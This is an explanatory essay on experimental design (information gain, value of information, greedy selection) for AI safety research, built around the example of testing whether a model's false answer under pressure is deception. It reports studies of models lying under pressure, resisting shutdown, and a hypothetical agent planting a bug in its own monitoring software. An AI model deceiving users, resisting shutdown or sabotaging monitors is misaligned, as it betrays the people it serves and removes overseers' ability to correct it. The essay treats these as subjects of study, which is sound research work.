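# Can AI agents choose informative experiments in open-ended safety research?

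## What choosing an experiment involves

Researchers run experiments to find out which of several explanations is true, or which of several methods works best. They can nearly always think of more experiments than they can run, so part of their work is deciding which one to run next. An experiment is informative when its possible results would change what the researcher believes or does. Statisticians and decision theorists know how to find such experiments once someone has written down the possible explanations, the results to expect under each, and the resources each experiment needs. In AI safety research, much of that information is missing, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

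An AI research agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots) connected to tools that let it search the literature, write and run code, and read the output. It can work for hours or days with little supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described agents that repeatedly searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained a model and tested it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel, which they call automated alignment researchers. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. People still mostly decide what the agents work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies. The assessors saw no sign that any of the four depended on agents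 to choose its research priorities or decide how to spend its budget.

Alignment researchers study whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, including in situations nobody tested, and how to train systems that do. Training a model produces billions of numbers whose roles no programmer wrote down, and interpretability researchers try to work out which internal computations produce a given behaviour. The properties alignment researchers most want to know about are hard to observe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from a model's internals, or experiments on weaker and safer models, and then have to judge how much the proxy reveals about the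 property they care about.

### A false answer under pressure

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft press statements, and the model states a false figure where the true one would embarrass the company. The model may not know the true figure (ignorance), or it may have misread the instruction as a request to invent a sample text (confusion). Or it may know the true figure and state another so that readers will believe it (deception), which is the only one of the three cases in which it lies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, likewise does not count an answer as deceptive if the model is mistaken, confused or has misread an option.

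Each of the three is a hypothesis, a candidate explanation specific enough to imply something about an experiment's result. Together they make up the investigator's hypothesis space. Before the experiment, the investigator gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. In this example, the priors are 0.5 for ignorance, 0.3 for confusion and 0.2 for deception. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented for illustration.

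A cheap experiment is to ask for the same figure again in a fresh conversation, in neutral words and with nothing at stake. The likelihood is the probability that an explanation gives to a particular result. If the model is ignorant, it might still hit on the correct figure one time in ten. If it was confused or deceptive before, it knows the figure, and with the pressure gone it should give it about nine times in ten. Bayes' rule combines priors and likelihoods into the posterior, the probability of each explanation once the result is in:

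P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) / P(result)

The denominator is the total probability of the result across all the explanations. If the model now answers correctly, the calculation is as follows.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a correct answer | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Confusion | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
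| Deception | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probability of deception rose from 0.2 to 0.36, but the probability of confusion rose by the same factor, so the result doesn't favor deception over confusion. The odds between them are still three to two. The neutral question can't separate the two explanations because we would expect the same answer under either one.

Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. For explanations with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a certainty has zero, and three equally likely explanations have 1.58. The priors above have an entropy of 1.49 bits. After the correct answer, 1.34 bits remain, so the investigator is almost as uncertain as before, though about something different. A wrong answer would have reduced the uncertainty more, raising the probability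 of ignorance to 0.90 and lowering the entropy to 0.57 bits.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used neutral questions in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put models into about 1,500 situations in which honesty conflicted with another aim, then asked about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers disagreed with one another, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter, which kept many cases of ignorance from being counted as lies. If the neutral answers agreed but contradicted the statement made under pressure, they counted a lie. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%.

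How much of this is deception depends on the scenarios. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check each answer for it, so a model that misread its instructions could be counted as lying. They do report that models, when asked, acknowledged having lied. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a reason to discount such admissions. The later question changes the text the model is processing, and the model may make up a reason that played no part in the original answer.

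Confusion is a plausible alternative explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* revisits a test from Palisade Research in which models had resisted shutdown as if to preserve themselves. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

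### The steps of a choice

Written out in full, choosing experiments is a loop.

1. List the explanations worth considering and give each a prior.
2. For each experiment on offer, predict how probable each result would be under each explanation.
3. Score the experiments and set the scores against their costs in computing time, money and people's hours. The score may be the expected information gain (the average reduction in entropy) or the value of information (how much better a later decision is expected to turn out).
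4. Run the experiment that comes out best.
5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The posterior becomes the prior of the next round.
6. Stop if the remaining uncertainty no longer affects what anyone would do, or if the budget is gone. Otherwise go back, to the second step or, if the result fits none of the explanations, to the first.

In the false-answer case, the neutral question is a sensible first experiment because it takes only a few queries and tests the most probable explanation. Asking it again would add little. The next experiment has to distinguish confusion from deception. One option, suggested by Shkolnikov's work, is to vary whether a false answer would help the company. If the model misstates the figure when the truth would embarrass the company but not when the truth would flatter it, deception becomes a more likely explanation. This experiment takes more work because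 someone has to write matched pairs of situations.

Another candidate is to state in the instruction that accuracy comes first, as Google DeepMind did. The second step is harder than it looks here. A confused model should now answer correctly, but a model that had lied because it thought the company wanted it to might well answer correctly too. The result would then separate the two explanations much less sharply than the investigator had hoped.

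### Research taste

Researchers seldom write any of this down. They rely on judgement, which they call research taste, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, means roughly the ability to choose good problems. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also include designing the experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, calls choosing the problem strategic taste and the other two tactical taste.

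In the false-answer case, picking the problem means deciding that false answers under pressure deserve a month's work when some other failure might matter more. Designing the experiment means thinking of the neutral question and working out beforehand which explanations it can and cannot distinguish. Interpreting the result means concluding from a correct answer to the neutral question that the false answer was probably not due to ignorance, without concluding that it was a lie. The loop above covers design and interpretation, but it starts only after somebody has picked a problem.

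Choosing a problem also takes longer to get better at than designing an experiment. Olah notes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their choice of problem only a few times a year. They may discover that an experiment is badly designed within an afternoon.

A test of an AI agent therefore has to specify which job it measures. Jaffe and Sherburn give every model the same problems, so their test measures design and interpretation, and a good score is no evidence of skill at picking problems. They also exclude programming, a separate skill, by having the models only describe experiments, which the same coding agent carries out for every model. Kanke gives agents a recent paper and lets them choose their own questions. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which of two published ideas gathered citations faster, a proxy for problem selection that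 its creators consider flawed.

### Well-specified and open-ended problems

Some research problems come with an agreed input for every step of the loop, and the one that Wen and colleagues gave their agents comes close. The task was to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues defined success in advance as the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels. The candidates were training methods. Each run returned a score, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. They could choose the next method without knowing why an earlier one had worked.

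The false-answer case has none of these advantages, and the first problem is the list of explanations. A language model scores the possible next words, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Shkolnikov points out that a model can score the truth highest and still produce the falsehood by chance. This would not be ignorance, confusion or deception. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes another possibility, citing work in which Gemini models often took a test environment for a puzzle or a consequence-free simulation in which they should play along. Researchers could add both explanations to the list, but no procedure can show that the list is then complete. The likelihoods are also guesses, and two competent researchers could differ on them by a factor of three. Nor is it clear how sure researchers should be that a model does not deceive before they stop looking.

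Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. They argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research because alignment researchers, unlike capabilities researchers, cannot usually measure what they are after. Many tasks also look crisper than they are. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, produces clear counts, but those counts depend on earlier decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues classify steering a whole body of research, including dividing resources among its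 directions, as a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If they are right, people cannot train agents to choose well simply by approving the choices that look good.

### Why the choice matters

When people had to program every experiment, that work limited how many they could run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time, though the computing still costs money. The question is then which experiments are worth running.

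Jaffe and Sherburn allow each attempt at a problem 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI work, which is enough for only twenty experiments at two hours per training run. They measure taste by how little computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score, so a researcher who needs half as much as another has twice the taste. By this measure, the best model they tested is ahead of their human experts. More hardware can only partly replace good choices, because a larger cluster fits more experiments into each round but doesn't add rounds in which to learn from earlier results. Kanke describes two ways of wasting computing time even when every experiment runs correctly: proposing experiments whose outcome is obvious beforehand, and being confidently wrong about what an experiment will show.

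Expert attention is even scarcer. Wen and colleagues say that they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Agents relieve some of this shortage but also add to it, because somebody has to decide what all their results mean. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments based on AI research to draw on much larger bodies of evidence, making it easier to miss that many results rest on the same assumption.

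In safety work, a badly chosen experiment can also lead to the wrong fix. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. This looks like sabotage, but the agent may have been confused or made a mistake. A clearer instruction might be enough if the agent was confused, but relying on it would be dangerous if the agent was scheming. Ten more recordings of the agent planting the same bug would use computing time and reviewers' hours without helping the company distinguish confusion from scheming.

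## Scoring a single experiment

Scoring an experiment before running it can show that it would be as uninformative as the ten extra recordings. The investigator works out how each possible result would change the remaining uncertainty (for expected information gain) or a later decision (for value of information), then averages over the results, weighted by probability. The two scores can lead to different choices of experiment.

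The example of the false figure in the press statement is small enough to score by hand. The priors were 0.5 for ignorance, 0.3 for confusion and 0.2 for deception. Suppose the investigator is considering three experiments that are easy to run and has written down how probable a correct response is under each explanation. These numbers are made up, as before.

| Experiment | Ignorance | Confusion | Deception |
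|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt, keeping the pressure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask for the figure neutrally, without pressure | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask the model to restate its instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Rewording leaves the pressure and the misleading instruction in place, so the false figure should reappear nine times in ten whichever explanation is true. The investigator adds the request to restate the instructions to the original conversation. An ignorant model understood its instructions and should repeat them accurately, while a confused one should repeat its misreading. A deceptive model might or might not misreport them to cover up the lie, so the investigator gives that prediction a probability of 0.5.

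### Expected information gain

Lindley introduced this score in 1956, using the measure of entropy that Claude Shannon had devised for communication. It is the entropy of the explanations now, minus the entropy that will remain on average once the result is in:

EIG = H(explanation) − Σ P(result) × H(explanation | result)

The neutral question is equally likely to get a correct or a wrong answer. A correct answer leaves 1.343 bits of uncertainty and a wrong one leaves 0.566, an average of 0.954. The investigator starts with 1.485 bits, so the expected gain is 0.531 bits.

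The same number comes out if the investigator asks how much the explanation would reveal about the result. This is the mutual information between the two:

EIG = H(result) − Σ P(explanation) × H(result | explanation)

The result of the neutral question is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew the true explanation, whichever it was, could predict the result with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The difference is again 0.531 bits. By Bayes' rule, the posterior divided by the prior equals the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the result. Each form is the average logarithm of one of these ratios, so the two forms agree.

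The second form shows that an experiment is most informative when the investigator cannot predict the result but could predict it confidently if they knew which explanation was true. An unpredictable result is not enough on its own. If a reworded prompt produced the false figure half the time under every explanation, the experiment would yield 0 bits, because all of the unpredictability would be noise. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) shows that choosing the experiment with the least predictable result does maximise information gain if the noise is the same in every experiment. The noise differs here, because the request to restate the instructions is noisy under deception and nearly noiseless otherwise. That request scores 0.547 bits, slightly more than the neutral question.

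With two possible results and three explanations, the calculation takes a few minutes. It becomes much harder when an experiment returns a continuous measurement or a long transcript. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that a computer must then simulate many results and, for each one, average over the possible explanations to find how probable that result was. For most problems, the standard method needs about 32 times as much computation to cut the mean squared error tenfold, while an ordinary average would need ten times as much. They say the amount of computation required has historically been the largest barrier to using these methods, though newer techniques have reduced it.

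### Estimating numbers in a known model

Much of the older theory deals with the narrower task of estimating the parameters of a formula that the researcher already trusts to describe how the data arise. This classical theory of optimal design grew out of farm trials in the early twentieth century.

Suppose a researcher assumes that the share of false answers rises in a straight line with the stakes. The stakes run from −1 (nothing to lose) to +1 (a great deal to lose), and the researcher wants to know the line's height and slope. Each measurement has a random error with variance σ². Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown numbers change. With two unknowns it is a two-by-two matrix, F, whose inverse gives the variances and covariance of the least-squares estimates. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of F as large as possible and so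 gives the smallest confidence region around the estimates. For n measurements at stakes x₁ to xₙ, the determinant is:

det F = (n Σxᵢ² − (Σxᵢ)²) / σ⁴

The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is largest, at n²/σ⁴, when half the measurements are at −1 and half at +1. Spreading them evenly along the scale cuts the determinant to about a third of that and triples the variance of the estimated slope.

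Expected information gain leads to the same kind of design. If the priors and errors follow normal distributions, the gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the prior covariance matrix's determinant to the posterior's. Huan and colleagues show that the experiment with the highest gain is then the one with the smallest posterior determinant. This criterion is the Bayesian version of D-optimality, and it approaches the classical version as the prior becomes vaguer.

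The recommended design depends entirely on assuming a straight line. It puts every measurement at one end or the other, so no result could reveal that false answers stay rare up to some level of stakes and then become common. Curved models are harder to design for because their Fisher information usually depends on the numbers the researcher wants to estimate. For example, the best way to find the stakes at which an AI model gives false answers half the time is often to test near that point, which nobody knows yet. Rainforth and colleagues object to using a best guess instead, since this ignores the uncertainty that the experiment should reduce.

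Ignorance, confusion and deception are not points on a scale, so experiments that distinguish between them can be scored by expected information gain but not by Fisher information. Expected information gain requires the true explanation to be among the candidates.

### Value of information

Suppose the company must decide whether to release the model. Releasing it is worth +1 if it is not deceptive and −9 if it is, and holding it back is worth 0. If p is the probability of deception, release has an expected utility (a probability-weighted average) of (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. The company should therefore release the model only if p is below 0.1. At present p is 0.2, so release has an expected utility of −1 and the company should hold the model back.

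The value of information compares the best action chosen after seeing the result with the best action chosen now:

VOI = Σ P(result) × max EU(action | result) − max EU(action)

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out this calculation for statistical sampling in 1961. Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966, using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid.

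If the model answers the neutral question wrongly, p falls to 0.04 and release is worth 0.6. If it answers correctly, p rises to 0.36 and the company holds the model back, as it would have done without the experiment. The two results are equally likely, so the question is worth 0.30. Asking the model to restate the instructions leaves p at 0.17 if it restates them correctly and at 0.24 if it doesn't. The company holds the model back in both cases, so this experiment is worth nothing to it.

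| Experiment | Bits | P(deception) if correct / incorrect | Decision if correct / incorrect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | 0 | 0.20 / 0.20 | hold / hold | 0 |
| Neutral question | 0.531 | 0.36 / 0.04 | hold / release | 0.30 |
| Restated instructions | 0.547 | 0.17 / 0.24 | hold / hold | 0 |

An investigator who ranked the experiments by bits of information would ask the model to restate its instructions, which would not help the company decide. The request has zero value for the decision if the company decides straight afterwards, but it could still be useful as one step in a series.

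A perfect test for deception would be worth 0.80, because the company could release the model in the 80% of cases where it is not deceptive and hold it back in the rest. No experiment can be worth more than that for this decision.

### Why the rankings differ

Most of the bits from the request to restate the instructions come from separating ignorance from confusion, which have the same payoffs for the company. One remedy is to count only the bits that concern deception. Rainforth and colleagues note that a researcher can define expected information gain for almost any quantity of interest. By this count, the neutral question yields 0.129 bits and the request to restate yields 0.006, so ranking the experiments by bits now gives the same order as ranking them by value.

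The best design can change a lot depending on which quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. Huan and colleagues describe a single sensor that measures a substance as it drifts and spreads from an unknown source. The best position for locating the source is very different from the best position for predicting how much of the substance will later reach a given spot.

Even bits about deception may not help the company. Suppose a test catches half of all deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. It yields 0.269 bits about deception, twice as many as the neutral question. Yet the test is worth 0, because the company withholds the model whatever the result. It was already going to do so if there was an alarm, and without one p falls only to 0.11, which is still too high for release. If the loss from a deceptive release were 7 instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.125 and the same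 test would be worth 0.10. People who agree on every probability, and therefore on the number of bits, can still disagree about the value of an experiment because they disagree about how bad a deceptive release would be.

Both scores rank some pairs of experiments the same way. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's. For example, if a careless assistant records one answer in ten wrongly, the neutral question gets no better for any purpose. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, requires every valid measure of information to respect this ordering. But the ordering leaves many pairs unranked, including the neutral question and the request to restate. The neutral question doesn't distinguish confusion from deception, and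 adding noise can't change that. The request to restate does distinguish them, and no amount of noise would remove that difference while still separating ignorance from both. Which experiment is better therefore depends on what the investigator wants to know.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) faced a similar gap when they trained language models to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded each question for its expected information gain, but this reward doesn't measure whether the player ever names the hidden object. So they added a second reward for a correct guess and a small penalty for every further question. The models had rarely made specific guesses in early trials, so training began with the second reward alone. After training, the smaller of their two models, with about seven billion parameters,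 won more than twice as often as before.

### Why free information does not hurt an ideal reasoner

The useless experiments in the table have a value of zero, and none has a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931 that later writers on the subject largely overlooked.

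The proof compares two quantities, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out compactly:

Decide now: max over actions of [Σ P(result) × EU(action | result)]

Look first: Σ P(result) × [max over actions of EU(action | result)]

Someone who decides now must choose one action for every possible result, while someone who looks first can choose a different action for each. The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so looking first is never worse on average. For the neutral question, releasing the model is worth −2.6 after a correct answer and +0.6 after a wrong one, which averages −1. The best single action is therefore to hold the model back, which is worth 0. Someone who sees the answer first can hold the model back after a correct answer, for 0, and release it after a wrong one, for 0.6, which averages 0.30. Looking first is strictly better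 whenever some possible result would make another action better than the original choice.

The theorem concerns averages, so true evidence can still mislead in a single case. In 2% of cases the model is deceptive and happens to get the neutral question wrong, so the company releases it and loses 9. In another 48% of cases the company rightly releases a model that it would otherwise have held back, and gains 1. The value of 0.30 is (0.48 × 1) − (0.02 × 9).

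The reasoner must also update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, but real organisations may do neither. If the company treated a correct restatement of the instructions as a pass and released the model, its expected utility would fall from 0 to −0.41, even though the information was free and true. Good's guarantee also relies on the reasoner's own probabilities, so it does not protect against bad predictions or a missing explanation.

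*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) lists further conditions. Whatever the reasoner learns must be true, and the possible pieces of evidence must not overlap. Pettigrew illustrates the second condition with Timothy Williamson's example of a clock that has one hand and no numerals. An observer can only narrow the time down to three neighbouring hours. If the hand points to 2, the observer learns only that it points to 1, 2 or 3. Two of those are odd, so the observer thinks the hour is probably odd. Looking misleads the observer in this way at every hour, so someone about to bet on odd or even should not look.

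Looking must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel and would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing a book. Wheeler describes the usual reply, that learning has a hidden downside in such cases. This saves the theorem, but it means the information was never free. The condition is often easy to meet with a language model, because asking a question in a fresh conversation does not change the parameters of the model being considered for release. They would change if the developer later trained the model on its answers.

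### Research with no decision in view

An interpretability researcher who wants to know how a model stores dates may have no release decision to inform and be unable to guess who will use the finding. Lindley proposed his measure for experimenters like this, who want to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision.

Expected information gain can still be a value of information if the decision is what probabilities to report. Suppose the researcher's payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true explanation. Their expected payoff is −1.485 before asking the neutral question and −0.954 on average afterwards. The improvement, 0.531 bits, is the question's expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives expected information gain in this way.

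Huan and colleagues credit the argument for this payoff to José Bernardo, who wanted a rule that was both proper and local. A rule is proper if researchers expect to score best by reporting what they actually believe, and local if the score depends only on the probability they gave to the truth. Only a logarithmic rule is both. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with a counterpart to Good's theorem. Under similar conditions, and with any strictly proper measure of accuracy, researchers never expect free evidence to make their beliefs less accurate.

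Scoring an experiment without reference to a decision still requires judging what matters, because the number of bits depends on how finely the investigator divides the explanations. Suppose the investigator splits ignorance into two equally probable kinds: the model never met the figure in training, or met it too rarely to retain it. An experiment that separated these two perfectly, but gave random results under confusion and deception, would score 0.5 bits, almost as many as the neutral question. A researcher studying memory might find this useful, but it would be worthless to the company. Pettigrew suggests giving some beliefs more weight than others when measuring accuracy. He would prefer a small improvement in his beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality to a large one in his beliefs about the number of blades of grass on his neighbour's lawn.

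The choice of score therefore depends on how much the investigator knows about how the result will be used. The company knows its options and can roughly estimate their payoffs, so it should use the value of information. A safety team that expects to make several decisions about deceptive models, but doesn't yet know which ones, would do better to count bits about deception. A researcher who cares about every distinction in the full list of explanations would do better to count bits about the whole list.

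*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) evaluates a system by how well it predicts the results of new experiments. But the system chooses its experiments by estimating how much information each would give about which model is right, because that is easier to calculate.

### Cost

An investigator can subtract an experiment's cost from its value of information once both are in the same unit. If +1 stands for $100,000 of benefit to the company, the neutral question is worth up to $30,000, and asking it costs almost nothing. Even a perfect test for deception would be worth no more than $80,000 for this decision, so the company should turn down a $100,000 evaluation. The cost also includes any harm from delay, such as the benefit lost if a study holds up the release for a month.

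A bit of information has no set monetary value, so researchers who measure information in bits usually fix a budget and look for the most informative experiment within it. Ranking experiments by bits per dollar can favour trivial ones. An experiment that yields 0.01 bits for a cent would rank above one that yields 0.5 bits for a dollar, even if repeating the cheaper experiment would provide no more information.

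Scoring also takes time and computation. Huan and colleagues point out that optimal design assumes planning an experiment is worth many calculations. In Twenty Questions, Hartmann and colleagues compared their trained models with a method that re-estimates the information gain of candidate questions at every turn, which costs more than 25 times as much to run. For the press statement, the investigator could ask all three questions in less time than two colleagues would need to agree on the nine probabilities in the first table. Scoring makes more sense for a training run that will occupy a cluster for a week.

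## Planning a series of experiments

The scores described so far rate one experiment at a time. The simplest way to plan a series, called greedy selection, is to run the experiment with the highest score, update the probabilities, and then score every experiment again. This can produce a very poor series because some experiments are useful only in combination.

Suppose investigators want to know whether a model answers a yes-or-no question the same way in an apparent safety test as in ordinary use. They think yes and no are equally likely in each setting, and that neither answer is evidence about the other. They can do two runs. In each run, they can ask the question in one setting and learn the model's answer there, or they can test for a difference directly by asking the model whether its answer depends on the setting. They expect the reply to the direct test to be right 60% of the time,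 with independent errors if they ask twice.

| Plan | Bits about whether the answers match | Chance of a correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Read one answer | 0 | 50% |
| Direct test once | 0.029 | 60% |
| Direct test twice | 0.057 | 60% |
| Read both answers | 1 | 100% |

Reading one answer leaves the probability of a match at one half, so it scores 0. The direct test scores 1 − H(0.6), or 0.029 bits, so greedy selection picks it. The result gives no evidence about either answer on its own, so reading an answer still scores 0 in the second round and greedy selection picks the direct test again. The investigators would need about 130 direct tests to be right 99% of the time, although two ordinary runs would have shown for certain whether the answers match.

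The example of two hidden bits comes from *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012). Many controlled comparisons have the same structure, since researchers may learn nothing about an effect from the control alone.

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova et al., 2021) proves that the expected information from a whole series of experiments is the sum of the expected gains at each step. Greedy selection maximizes the expected gain at each step but ignores how that choice affects later gains. The paper compares greedy selection to cutting a line twice to make the pieces as even as possible. A greedy chooser cuts in the middle and then at a quarter or three quarters, while the best cuts are at one third and two thirds.

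### When greedy selection is good enough

Greedy selection works well if experiments become less useful as results accumulate. In the press-statement example, the neutral question is worth 0.531 bits on its own. It adds only 0.264 bits on average if the investigator has already asked the model to restate its instructions and the two responses are independent under each explanation. Both experiments help to separate ignorance from confusion, so the information they provide partly overlaps.

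Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, turn this into an exact condition. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected benefit of experiment e to someone who has seen the results ψ. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

for every experiment e not yet run, whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. Golovin and Krause also require that no experiment has a negative expected benefit. Under these conditions, a greedy chooser who runs k experiments obtains on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best adaptive plan with k experiments.

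The proof bounds the gap between the greedy chooser's expected benefit so far and that of the best plan. Running all k of the best plan's experiments now would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, none of them can add more later than the best single experiment would add now, so that experiment must close at least a kth of the gap. After k greedy steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e. For two experiments, the greedy chooser is guaranteed at least 75% of the best plan's expected benefit.

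In the two-bit example, greedy selection gets less than 6% of the available information. Reading the second answer is worth 0 bits before the investigators know the first and 1 bit afterwards. The condition fails because this benefit rises. Golovin and Krause call such combinations synergies. Their extreme case is a treasure hunt in which groups of results jointly encode the treasure's location. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best plan's benefit on every problem of this kind.

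The guarantee weakens gradually if the scores are inaccurate. A chooser who always picks an experiment at least half as good as the best one available still gets at least 39% of the best plan's benefit.

Information gain can violate the condition even without synergies. Suppose an explanation has a probability of 1%, and a test for it is right 90% of the time. The test gives 0.025 bits of information on average. If it comes out positive, the probability rises to 8% and an independent repeat gives 0.18 bits on average, because the first result has made the investigator less certain. Krause and Guestrin prove the weaker claim that information gain has diminishing returns on average if the results are independent once the truth is known. Greedy selection then gets at least 63% of the information in the best fixed set of experiments. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy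 selection is near-optimal for adaptive choices with noisy results if the noise leaves the results distinct enough. If it doesn't, greedy selection can fail to pick informative tests.

Investigators can sometimes fix greedy selection by changing what they count. If they count bits about the pair of answers instead of about whether the answers match, each reading scores 1 bit and greedy selection reads both. But Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that counting every distinction can be wasteful. Suppose there are n equally likely explanations, each with its own test, and only the last would change the investigator's answer. The test for that explanation is enough, but an investigator who counts all bits has no reason to prefer it and may need about n/2 tests.

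Golovin and colleagues propose a different score, EC². It weights each pair of explanations that would lead to different answers by the product of their probabilities. The investigator then picks the test expected to eliminate the most weight relative to the resources it uses. This removes the synergies from the score but doesn't fix the two-bit example, where the direct test still narrowly outscores reading an answer, 0.190 to 0.188.

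### Finding the best option

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know which option works best. Suppose a safety team is comparing three training methods by the percentage of truthful answers the trained model gives under pressure. The team's uncertainty about each score follows a normal distribution, and one more run would measure one method's score with a standard error of one percentage point.

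| Method | Estimated score | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Knowledge gradient | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 72 | 0.00 points | 0.50 bits |
| B | 68 | 5 | 78 | 1.12 points | 2.35 bits |
| C | 40 | 8 | 56 | 0.00 points | 3.01 bits |

The upper confidence bound is the estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation, here two. It favours options that could plausibly turn out best. The knowledge gradient is the expected improvement in the team's final pick from one more run. This is the value of information from the previous section, applied to the choice of method. Under either rule, the team would run B next. If it maximised information gain instead, it would run C, because C's score is the most uncertain, even though C has almost no chance of being the best method.

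Bayesian optimisation, which many laboratory robots use, applies such rules to large sets of options. It uses a statistical model to predict the scores of untested options from those of similar tested ones. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, every trial also earns a reward, so the chooser has to balance learning about uncertain options against using the ones that already look good. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a similar aim.

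The knowledge gradient also looks only one step ahead. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) proves a bound on the policy's performance when the objective is adaptive submodular, and shows that the value of information has diminishing returns when there are two options.

Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design* that maximising a measurement is a poor aim for someone who wants to understand a system. They defined a score that is high where measurements change sharply between neighbouring samples, then used Bayesian optimisation to look for high scores. In a simulated X-ray study of a material with four phases, this performed roughly ten times better than an evenly spaced grid of measurements. The search missed the transitions between phases when they pursued the highest predicted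 score without accounting for uncertainty. An optimiser can therefore help someone understand a system, but only if someone first works out a score for that purpose.

### Running experiments in parallel

With several processors, researchers can start a batch of experiments before seeing any results. Choosing the experiments with the highest individual scores can fill the batch with near-duplicates, so it is better to score the information from the whole batch. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design* (2020) does this for infection tests that pool samples from several people. Its algorithm builds one pool at a time, repeatedly adding the person who contributes the most information beyond the tests already in the batch. This is still greedy, so it would fail on the two bits, though scoring every possible pair of experiments would succeed.

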